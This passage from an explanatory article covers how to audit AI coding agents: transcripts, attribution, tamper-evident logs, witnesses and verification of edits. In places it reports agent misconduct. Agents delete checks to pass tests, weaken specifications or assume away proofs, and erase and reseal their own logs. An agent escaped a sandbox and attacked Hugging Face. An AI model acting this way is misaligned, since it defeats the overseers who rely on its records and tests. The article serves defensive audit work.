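| Full session | What did the user ask for, and what had the model read before each edit? | Anything that happened outside the harness | A copy of every file and command output the agent read |

If the agent deletes the ownership check to make a test pass, then notices the mistake and restores it, the final diff shows neither edit. The sequence of operations shows both, and the full session also shows the test output that led to them. A list of calls to the edit tool omits changes made through the shell, but snapshots of the files, like Cline's, include them.

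A full session takes far more space than a diff. To change one line of `invoices.py`, the agent reads all seventeen lines, and on a larger task it may read dozens of files and run the tests many times. Git stores identical files only once, which keeps Entire's snapshots small, but each session adds a new transcript. Danjou found no rule for deleting old transcripts, so the metadata branch also accumulates sessions from abandoned work.

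Privacy is the more serious concern. If the agent reads a configuration file with a database password, the password is in the transcript, even if the agent never edits that file. A failed test may print a customer's name and address, and the user's prompts may contain remarks about colleagues. Entire pushes complete transcripts to a branch that everyone with access to the repository can read, and Danjou lists this as a problem for organisations in which people have different access rights.

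Removing a secret from Git after it has been committed means rewriting the history, and copies people already downloaded will still contain it. If the secret is a password, the owner has to change it anyway. Before storing a transcript, a program can search it for passwords, but it detects only certain patterns and can't determine whether an ordinary-looking sentence is confidential.

A project can instead keep the transcript on a server with its own access rules and store only a link with the code, as Agent Trace allows. It can then delete old sessions after, say, a year. For most commits, the diff and the list of operations will be enough. For changes to code such as the ownership check, the project has good reason to keep the session longer, because the session contains Dana's request.

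### Histories made of node operations

Even a short list of edits can be hard to read if it consists of text patches. Suppose the agent moves `delete_invoice` above `load_invoice` and changes nothing else. Git's default method looks for the smallest number of changed lines. Because six lines are the same in both functions, it produces this diff, shortened here:

```diff
-def load_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
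+def delete_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
     row = db.execute(
     ...
-    return row[1]
+    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
 
-def delete_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
+def load_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
     row = db.execute(
     ...
-    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
+    return row[1]
```

It looks as if the agent had renamed both functions and swapped their last lines. A reviewer has to work out that nothing else changed. `git blame` now attributes four lines to the agent's commit, although the agent only moved them.

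A log of syntax-tree operations would record the same edit as "move `delete_invoice` before `load_invoice`". A rename would be one entry instead of three replacements in two files. If the log names the function, an investigator can list every operation on `load_invoice` without following its line numbers from one version to the next. This only works after a rename if each node has a permanent identifier, like those in Freudenthaler and Göschka's editor.

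The advantage disappears when the operation is too coarse. For the administrator change, CodeStruct's call replaces all of `load_invoice`, so a log of such calls shows eight lines of new code when only one condition changed. A good record would include both the operation and a diff within the function. Kim and colleagues measured how node operations affect agents, but not whether people understand the resulting history faster, so the case for readability rests on examples like these.

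### What happens to attribution as the code changes

An attribution record describes the code at one moment. Later work on the project can break the link between the record and the line in several ways.

Rebasing replays commits on top of a newer version of the project and gives each one a new hash, so an Agent Trace record that refers to the old hash no longer matches. A trailer survives because Git copies the commit message. Entire's link, which uses a random number instead of the commit's hash, also survives. *agentdiff 0.1.25*, a tool that stores Agent Trace records, also identifies each record by a random number. According to a comment in its code, this number survives rebasing, but `git blame` returns a commit hash, so the tool still needs a way to find the record from the new hash.

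Jujutsu, another version control system, avoids the problem by giving each change an identifier that stays the same when its commit is rewritten. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* shows how to trace a line to its session. One command returns the line's change identifier, a text search finds the record with that identifier, and the record links to the session.

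Squashing combines several commits into one. Danjou points out that if a project squashes five commits with Entire trailers as it merges them, the trailers disappear. The transcripts remain on the metadata branch, but the merged commit no longer links to them. Many teams squash every change they merge. They could copy the trailers into the merged commit's message, but they would then know only that one of the five sessions produced a given line.

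If a formatter changes the indentation of `invoices.py`, `git blame` attributes every changed line to the formatting commit. Git can ignore changes in spacing or skip commits that the project has listed. The content hash doesn't help unless the tool removes spacing before computing it, and the specification doesn't cover whether it should.

Copying can cause attribution errors. If Dana copies the administrator exception from `load_invoice` into another function, `git blame` lists her as the author, although a model wrote the text. A content hash can find an exact copy of a whole range, but not three lines copied out of a range of twenty. It can also match code that nobody copied, such as the two identical ownership checks in the original file, even if different people wrote them.

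Lines that a person has rewritten are the most difficult to attribute because there may be no correct answer to who wrote them. Suppose Dana later replaces `is_admin` with `is_staff` in a condition the agent wrote. `git blame` now shows only her commit for that line, even though the rest of the condition is unchanged. To find the agent's edit, an investigator has to repeat the lookup on earlier versions of the line. After a few such edits, reading the line's whole history is more useful than asking whether it is "AI-written".

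### How developers edit AI-written code

How much this matters depends on how often people rewrite what a model has written. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) studied 53,614 edits by 1,141 developers. The data came from a code editor extension that offered completions from 20 models. The extension saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second, so the researchers could follow each accepted completion through later versions.

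Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and the number of edits fell steeply after that. At the end, most completions were either fully intact or gone, and in 36% of cases developers had contributed less than 5% of the final code. A record made when the developer accepts a completion will therefore often describe code that no longer exists 15 minutes later. A record made at the commit avoids most of this problem. It will also need the "mixed" label less often than one might expect, because developers tend to keep code whole or delete it.

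But the edits developers did make were often important. The researchers classified 56% of the edited versions as changing what the code does, 14% as improving its quality and 10% as adjusting details such as names and values. If a record left out small human edits, readers could attribute behaviour to the model that a person had added.

The study probably underestimates heavy rewriting. The researchers kept an edited version only if it was similar enough to the original completion, which excluded the most heavily changed code. They also studied completions, which are usually shorter than an agent's edits, and followed the median completion for only 50 minutes. For agents, Liang and colleagues cite a separate study of 18,000 sessions in which developers kept 44% of the agent-written code.

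### Why a stated reason is not proof

Suppose the investigator finds the agent's explanation in the transcript: "I added the exception for administrators because the tests require it." The investigator can easily check part of this by running the tests on the previous commit. If they pass without the exception, the explanation is wrong.

If they fail, the explanation fits the facts, but the model may still have made the edit for another reason, such as a comment in `views.py` that said "admins can see everything". A model writes an explanation the same way it writes code, by producing likely text from the conversation so far, not by looking up a record of the computation that produced the edit. So it can give a plausible reason that didn't affect the edit and leave out one that did. A plan that the model writes before the edit is somewhat better evidence, because the model reads the plan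 as it writes the edit, but other text in the conversation can also influence the edit.

With the full session, an investigator can test a suspected cause by restoring the conversation to the point just before the edit and running the model many times, with and without the comment in the text of `views.py`. If the exception appears in 18 of 20 runs with the comment and in 2 of 20 without it, the comment very probably contributed. The test requires the same version of the model with the same settings, and the company that runs the model may have withdrawn that version by then.

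An unaltered transcript is good evidence of what the harness sent to the model, including the user's request, and what the model sent back. But the summary that Entire stores with each checkpoint is the agent's last message, and an agent may also have written the commit message. Both can help an auditor decide what to check, but an auditor who accepts either as the reason for an edit is relying on the model's own account.

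## Making the record tamper-evident and complete

A transcript is only good evidence if nobody has altered it, and anyone who can write to the file can alter it. Suppose Dana's company keeps the harness's log on its own server. An employee could delete the line that records the edit to hide the cause of the invoice leak. Hashes can expose the deletion if somebody outside the company has stored the right values, but they can't expose an edit that never reached the log.

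### A hash chain

With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two different inputs that have the same hash. A hash chain computes each entry's hash from the record and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. These are four records from Dana's session, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

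```

h0 = 0000
r1  10:02:05  edit invoices.py  refused, two matches  h1 = 8c1f
r2  10:02:31  edit invoices.py  line 6 replaced       h2 = 27d0
r3  10:03:10  run pytest        2 passed              h3 = e5b4
r4  10:04:02  git commit        done                  h4 = 93aa
```

To check an entry, a program joins the previous entry's stored hash to the record, hashes the result and compares it with the entry's own stored hash. Suppose the employee changes `invoices.py` in r2 to `README.md`. The check of entry 2 now gives 5e72 instead of 27d0, so it fails. The other three checks still pass because the employee hasn't changed the stored hashes they use. If the employee replaces 27d0 with 5e72, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its stored hash was computed from 27d0. So the employee also has to recompute h₃ and h₄.

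Nothing prevents that. The employee can delete r2 altogether and compute new hashes for the two records after it:

h₂′ = H(h₁ ‖ r₃)
h₃′ = H(h₂′ ‖ r₄)

The log now has three entries, every check passes, and the record of the edit to line 6 is gone. The hash function uses no secret key, so anyone with write access to the log can do this in a fraction of a second.

A secret key helps protect the record against some attackers. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs, traces one such method to Schneier and Kelsey. The method protects entries written before an intruder took over the machine, but an operator who has kept the original key can still rewrite everything.

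### A witness

A witness is a party outside the log owner's control that stores the log's length and latest hash. Suppose a witness stored length 4 and hash 93aa. An auditor who later receives a log with only three entries sees that an entry is missing. If an employee adds an invented entry to restore the length, the fourth hash no longer matches 93aa. The comparison still works after the log has grown to 900 entries, because the auditor only checks the hash at position 4.

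A record is protected once the witness stores a hash that covers it. If the witness last visited between r1 and r2, the employee can delete r2 before the next visit without leaving a trace, so a witness that visits once a day leaves up to a day's records exposed.

The auditor also needs to get the stored values from the witness, not from the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log running within the operator's trust domain still requires trust in the operator. With several witnesses, a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different witness. *NovaFabric* adopts a scheme in which independent witnesses jointly sign each stored hash before anyone accepts it.

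Git's history is also a hash chain, so a code host or a colleague with an up-to-date copy can act as a witness for commits. Neither has a record of the agent's actions between commits.

A chain makes legitimate deletion harder too. If the company has to erase a customer's address from r2, the hash of entry 2 will no longer match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, keeps the encrypted text of each action outside the chain. The chain covers only a hash of the text and the decision about the action, so it still verifies after the system erases the text at the end of the retention period. But if the text was short, such as a name, somebody could recover it by hashing guesses, unless the hash also covered a random value that the system has erased.

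### Halo-record

Brian Kuan's halo-record is an open-source Python package that implements a chain and a witness. It had about 5,300 lines of code in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. The package adds one line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval.

PyPI's *halo-record* computes each record's SHA-256 hash from the record's other fields, including the previous record's hash. It first puts them into a standard form so that spacing and field order can't affect the result. The first record uses 64 zeros as the previous hash. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation without a key.

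The package stores a hash and a redacted summary of each tool call's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. This helps keep passwords and customers' data out of the log, but an auditor can't reconstruct a code edit, such as the change to `load_invoice`, from these records. The auditor can only confirm that a copy of the call from elsewhere is genuine.

The package's documentation also overstates what a witness can do. It correctly warns that an operator can leave records out, or delete them and reseal the chain, but it presents a witness as the way to prove completeness. The witness receives only a count and a hash, so it can't detect that an operator never wrote a record. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service, and told Help Net Security that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

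### Proving that one record is in a large log

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company recovered about 17,600 of its actions. Suppose an auditor wants to check that one action belongs to a log of that size. With a hash chain, the auditor needs that record and all the records after it, which could be nearly the whole log and may contain other people's data. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

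```
              root = H(a ‖ b)
             /               \
     a = H(l1 ‖ l2)     b = H(l3 ‖ l4)
       /       \          /       \
  l1=H(r1)  l2=H(r2)  l3=H(r3)  l4=H(r4)
```

The witness stores the root. To prove that r2 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor r2, l1 and b. The auditor hashes r2 to get l2, combines it with l1 to get a, combines a with b, and compares the result with the stored root. If r2 were different, the result would be different.

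The proof needs one hash per level, and each level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A tree of 17,600 records needs 15 levels, because 14 hold only 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The proof for one record is therefore at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 KB.

The operator can use a similar proof to show that today's log begins with all of yesterday's. A witness can then check, without reading any records, that the operator has only added to the log. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on both kinds of proof.

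### Signed commits and build attestations

A hash shows that data hasn't changed, but not who produced it. For that, somebody signs the data with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. In software projects, people and services sign different things:

| Signature | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Git commit | The snapshot of the files, the pointer to the previous commit, the author, time and message | Who or what wrote the lines, and whether the signer read them |
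| in-toto attestation | The hash of a file and a statement about it, such as "these tests passed" | Whether the statement is true |
| SLSA provenance | The hash of a built program and a statement of which source and build service produced it | Whether the source code is correct or secure |

A signed commit is better evidence of who made a change than Git's author field, which anybody can set. But if the agent works under a developer's account and her signing key is unlocked, it can sign commits in her name. Her signature then shows only that someone or something with access to her key made the commit. Rebasing or squashing creates new commits, which don't keep the old signatures.

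in-toto is a framework for signed statements about the steps between source code and finished software. SLSA defines what such a statement must contain for a build and sets levels of protection. At level 3, the build service has to keep its signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps. An agent that can edit those steps can still put bad code into the program, but it can't sign a false account of which commit the program came from.

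*NovaFabric*'s logging component, NovaSeal, uses in-toto's signature format for the complete record of an agent's session. It adds a timestamp from an outside service, which proves that the record existed by a certain time, and enters the record in a Merkle log.

### Missing and false records

The witness system catches an operator who deletes or changes a record after the witness's visit, but not one whose harness never wrote the record or wrote a false one at the time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a public blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

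In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider's log and then made aider log falsely. In 14 runs aider left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model hadn't written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also omit actions by accident. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument.

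Careful reading cannot replace a better record, because readers miss many alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked three models and a panel of people to identify the altered logs. Two of the models caught 49%, and the third caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the genuine logs. The panel caught 37% by majority vote.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log from the audited party alone can't establish whether every change had approval. Dana's session, for example, could have gone two ways. In one version, the agent took only the four recorded actions, all with approval. In the other, it also used `sed` to remove the ownership check from `delete_invoice` without approval, and the harness didn't log that edit. The logs are identical, so a method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. Either "yes" or "no" would be wrong for one version, so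 the only safe answer is "undecidable". Hash chains, signatures and witnesses don't change this, because they too are the same in both versions.

The proof doesn't apply if the auditor has a record that the audited party can't control. For code edits, the repository can partly serve as such a record. The auditor applies the logged edits to the earlier commit and compares the result with the new commit. This comparison would reveal the `sed` change, but not a change that the agent made and undid before the commit.

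### Who writes the log

A complete record therefore usually needs more than one writer, and each possible writer has access to different information.

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The model's notes and the actions it reports | Anything the agent doesn't report | The agent |
| The harness | The user's request, the model's replies, tool calls and results | Changes that a shell command makes to files | Whoever controls the harness, and the agent if it can write to the log |
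| The operating system | Programs started, files changed, exit codes | The request and the text of the conversation | An administrator of the machine |
| The code host | Pushes, accounts, reviews and merges | Everything before the push | The host |

The first two rows can describe the same case in practice. Halo-record's hook for Claude Code runs with the user's permissions, as the agent's shell commands normally do. Unless a sandbox protects the log file, the agent can use a shell command to delete an entry and recompute the chain.

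Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then built a separate ledger, in which a proxy outside the harness's control stored every message between the harness and the model, and a second component recorded the processes started and files changed. A program compared this ledger with the harness's log, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the log as fabrications or changes.

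In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. The search for fabrications raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. OpenAI's stored copies of the 708 model calls matched the ledger byte for byte, so in these runs even the operator couldn't have rewritten the model's messages unnoticed. However, the tests covered only five harnesses in total, and tasks lasted at most seven minutes.

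One experiment shows why the ledger needs both parts. The researchers changed the output of a failing test to "passed" before it reached the model or the log, so the stored messages and the log contained the same false result. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code revealed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had really failed.

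### The logs of the July 2026 intrusion

An agent in an OpenAI test of hacking skills escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July that the company "was able to recover". Hugging Face had retrieved only some of the agent's logs, from an outside server that the agent had taken over as a base, so the true number of actions may be higher. The timeline's summary doesn't specify which logs were missing.

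The agent could run commands as an administrator on that server, so it could have altered or deleted its logs. A hash chain on the same machine wouldn't have ruled this out. Hugging Face matched the recovered actions against its own platform's logs, much as Dai and colleagues compared their two records. Any action that left no trace in either source remains unknown.

Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct so many actions by hand and used AI models to rebuild the timeline and decode the agent's commands. Reading every action at a rate of one per minute would take a person twelve days without a break. Logs meant for an investigation therefore need a format that programs can process. Zhao and colleagues also recommend giving each action an identifier that appears in every log that mentions it, so an auditor can match the entries without guessing from times and file names.

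### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act's original text requires the companies that provide or use such a system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or a witness, and Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't name the records that would settle a particular claim.

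These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards needed for compliance were late. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

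A coding agent normally falls outside Article 12, because writing software isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III. The product rules are also unlikely to cover it, because they apply mainly to AI that serves a safety function, and the new regulation excludes systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance or automation. But the classification depends on how the system is used, so a company that uses an agent's records to evaluate its programmers could be running a high-risk system.

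If Dana's agent writes a program that ranks job applicants, that program may be high-risk. If it is, Article 12 requires logs of how the program operates, not of how the agent edited its code, although other parts of the Act require documentation of the program's development.

Technical standards for logging are still in preparation. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained format that refers to the AI Act, but it is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and which has no official standing. Another draft, on identity management for agents, requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao and colleagues found that its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as the recipient of an email. Such a record could show that an agent edited a file without showing which one.

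## Why a well-formed edit can still behave wrongly

A complete and genuine log shows which edit an agent made, but not whether the edit was right. Suppose an agent tidies up `load_invoice` and changes one character in its last line:

```diff
-    return row[1]
+    return row[0]
```

The function now returns the owner's customer number instead of the total. If Alice is customer 7 and owes 4,200 cents, the page shows her a total of 7. The file still parses, because the syntax tree differs from the previous one only in one constant. If customer numbers and totals are both integers, the edit also type-checks.

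A stricter grammar wouldn't help, because whether `row[0]` is the total depends on the text of the SQL query and on what the database does with it, and a grammar describes neither. A grammar that forbids `return row[0]` would reject a correct version of the function whose query asks for `total, owner` in that order. It would also accept a wrong version that stores `row[0]` in a variable and then returns the variable.

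If the project had separate types for customer numbers and amounts of money, and somebody had declared which column holds which, a type checker could reject this mix-up. But it would still accept a function that returned the total of the wrong invoice. This is one reason Trellis got more files to compile without resolving significantly more tasks.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out a general method for checking whether a program behaves correctly. It covers properties of a program's behaviour, meaning those that two programs either both have or both lack if they give the same results on the same inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

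"Returns the invoice's total" is such a property. Suppose somebody had a checker that always decided it correctly. Then take any program q and build this function:

```python
def load_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    run(q)    # run q in isolation and discard its output
    # the correct body of load_invoice follows
```

The function returns the total if q finishes and never returns if q runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore show whether q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So the checker can't exist. A grammar that accepts exactly the programs that return the total can't exist either, because the parser for a programming language always reaches an answer and could therefore serve as the checker.

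The theorem still allows proofs that a particular program is correct. It also allows a sound checker, but a sound checker that always gives an answer has to reject some correct programs. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes one such rejection. A model correctly judged two programs equivalent, but the formal check reported that they weren't, because the model had described them to the checker too imprecisely.

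The theorem doesn't apply to parsing, which concerns only a program's text, or to a single test run with a time limit.

### Example tests

For the original `load_invoice`, a test with one chosen input could look like this:

```python
def test_owner_sees_total():
    db = database_with_invoice(id=1, owner=7, total=4200)
    assert load_invoice(db, User(id=7), 1) == 4200
```

With `row[0]` the function returns 7, so the test fails. If the programmer had happened to choose 7 for the total too, the test would pass. A test that only checks that Alice gets no error message would also pass. A test takes a few lines of code and usually runs in well under a second, but it covers one input, and somebody has to know the right result.

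Agents often write their own tests, so a model that misunderstands a request can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how well tests identify correct patches. In one study, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests that a model had written, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the system revised patches until they passed the model's tests, 251 passed, but 64 of those failed the hidden tests. Revision therefore added 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the model's tests.

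Another study in the review measured whether model-written tests can distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one in 59.3% of 619 tasks. But they also sorted a whole pool of other patches correctly in only 9.2% of tasks. The harness can also misread the test results. In a third study, correcting how the harness read the test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches.

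### How often patches that pass are wrong

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a typical wrong patch. A user of the mathematics library SymPy had reported that, with automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with real coordinates could raise an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch passed the benchmark's tests, but it skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed both the false error and the valid error for coordinates that really were imaginary.

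Researchers examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a model write tests to compare the patches with the developers' fixes, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently on at least one input.

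A differing patch can still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, which shows how often a bug report doesn't specify the right behaviour. From this sample they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, but the true share is higher if many of the undecided ones were wrong too.

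The problem persists with stronger models. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 500 tasks, and 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. A second model then searched for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. It found such inputs for almost a third of the passing patches (26.8% of all 500 tasks), leaving 58.2% of tasks with a patch that passed the tests and showed no difference. Some of the patches that differed are probably acceptable alternatives, as in the earlier study.

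Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, apply a broader standard. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, but approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for that approval rate, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

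A refusal doesn't always mean that the code behaves wrongly. The maintainers refused some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

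Tests can also reject a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

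In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for implementation details that the task didn't require. One task was to make the program pyreverse read Python's type annotations. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a SymPy function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs. A further 5.1% had other faults.

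The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks and can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because models fail tasks with faulty tests more often, which makes those tasks more likely to enter the audit. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and nobody checked the tasks outside the audit in the same way. METR's maintainers looked at 27 tasks with patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one, but that sample is small.

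OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested had seen some of the tasks or their solutions during training. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix for one task. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without such knowledge. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

Adding stricter tests can create new faults of this kind. Wu and colleagues cite a project that generated extra tests for all 500 tasks. Its researchers found that for 53 tasks, some of the new tests accepted only the particular behaviour of the developers' fix, so they had to revise or remove those tests.

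These findings weaken some claims about edit tools more than others. Kim and colleagues compared CodeStruct with text tools on this benchmark. A task that no reasonable solution can pass lowers both scores equally, but if a model happens to choose the name `get_annotation` in one run and another name in the next, the score changes for reasons unrelated to the edit tool. That could explain the small gains of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not the much larger gain of GPT-5-nano.

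Training a model on the solutions can also distort the comparison. A model that has memorized which function the developers changed gains little from a tool for finding it, so the benchmark may understate how much such tools help on unfamiliar code. Counts of failed edits are better evidence about an edit tool because they don't depend on the hidden tests. A score such as "67% of tasks solved" doesn't show that an agent can correctly resolve 67% of real bug reports.

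### Property-based tests

In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule that should hold for many inputs, and a library generates the inputs. With the Python library Hypothesis, a test for the invoice function could look like this:

```python
@given(owner=integers(1, 10**6), total=integers(0, 10**6))
def test_returns_total(owner, total):
    db = database_with_invoice(id=1, owner=owner, total=total)
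    assert load_invoice(db, User(id=owner), 1) == total
```

Hypothesis runs the test with many pairs of numbers. The `row[0]` version fails as soon as the two numbers differ, so the programmer's unlucky choice of numbers can't hide the mistake. But a pass only means that Hypothesis found no counterexample among the inputs it tried. If the function went wrong only for owner 583,204, the test would probably miss it.

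These tests take time to run, and writing them requires finding a rule that is both true and useful, and generating valid inputs. Models can now do much of this work. *PBT-Bench* (2026) contains 100 problems based on 40 Python libraries, with planted bugs that the libraries' own tests don't catch. The best agent's tests found 83% of the bugs.

A model can also state a false rule and then report a bug that doesn't exist. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz and DeVoe, 2025) tested an agent on 100 popular Python packages, and 56% of the agent's reports described real bugs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tried two such agents on databases, compilers and other large programs. Of the 180 reports filed, 44 were duplicates of other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the others and fixed 23.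 In all three studies, models wrote the tests for existing software, so the results don't show how many errors the method would catch in agents' own edits.

### Comparing the old and new versions

If an edit is only meant to tidy the code, the old version can supply the expected results. A program runs both versions on the same generated inputs and reports any difference in their results. For Alice's invoice, the old version returns 4,200 and the new one returns 7. Nobody has to state a rule, but the program must be able to run both versions with identical copies of the database. As with property-based tests, a pass means only that the program found no difference.

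*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) used differential fuzzing to check code that six models had simplified or made faster. Depending on the model, 19 to 35% of the supposedly equivalent versions behaved differently from the originals. The existing tests missed about 21% of the versions that differed. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and short exercises.

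When an edit should change behaviour, the comparison has to be limited to cases the edit shouldn't affect. The administrator change should make no difference to ordinary users, so a harness can compare the two versions on their requests only and treat any difference as a mistake. This would catch a `row[0]` that slipped in along with the new condition, but it would miss the misplaced brackets from the first section, which cause a crash only when an administrator asks for an invoice that doesn't exist.

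### Proving that two versions are equivalent

Equivalence checking replaces the sample of inputs with a proof that

old(x) = new(x) for every input x

By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so the tools work on restricted kinds of code or sometimes return no answer. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a tool that moves a piece of a Rust function into a new function and then tries to prove that the program's behavior has not changed. It translates the old and new code into the language of the proof assistant Coq and constructs the proof there, without annotations from the programmer.

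In that system, an ordinary refactoring tool makes the edit. For model-written code, the nearest result is ChopChop's, which applies to a language without loops or stored data. A proof about `load_invoice` would also need a mathematical description of the database. An equivalence proof shows only that the new version behaves like the old one, so any bug in the old version remains.

### Proof against a written specification

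A specification describes the intended behaviour in a formal language, independently of any earlier version. For the original `load_invoice`, it could include this:

For every database db, user u and invoice i in db:
if owner(i) = u.id, then load_invoice(db, u, i) = total(i)

A second clause would require a `PermissionError` in all other cases. A verifier such as Dafny turns the program and the specification into logical formulas and searches for a proof that the program always satisfies the specification. It would reject the `row[0]` version, because it would have to prove that every customer's number equals their total, which is false. In other systems, such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof and a small program checks each step. The checker rejects a wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

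Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best single model solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. The tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models did not have to write the specifications.

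A harness has to make sure that the model proves what it was asked to prove. A model could weaken the specification, or skip the hard part of the proof with a command such as "assume this is true", which verifiers accept and programmers use for unfinished work. The training system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore compares the returned specification with the original and searches the proof for unproved assumptions.

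Ma and colleagues applied formal proof to real bug reports by writing a specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Proving everything that a fix depends on would take too long, so their method covers only the new or changed code. It uses axioms, which are statements assumed true in the proof, to describe the existing functions that this code calls. For the invoice file, one axiom would be that the database returns the owner first and the total second. Programs test each axiom against the real function on many inputs.

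Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on an average of 95.1% of the tasks when given a correct specification, and 85.0% without one. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the figure to 88.2%. The specifications may also have supplied details missing from the bug reports, because the agent that wrote them had access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests. When Opus wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one.

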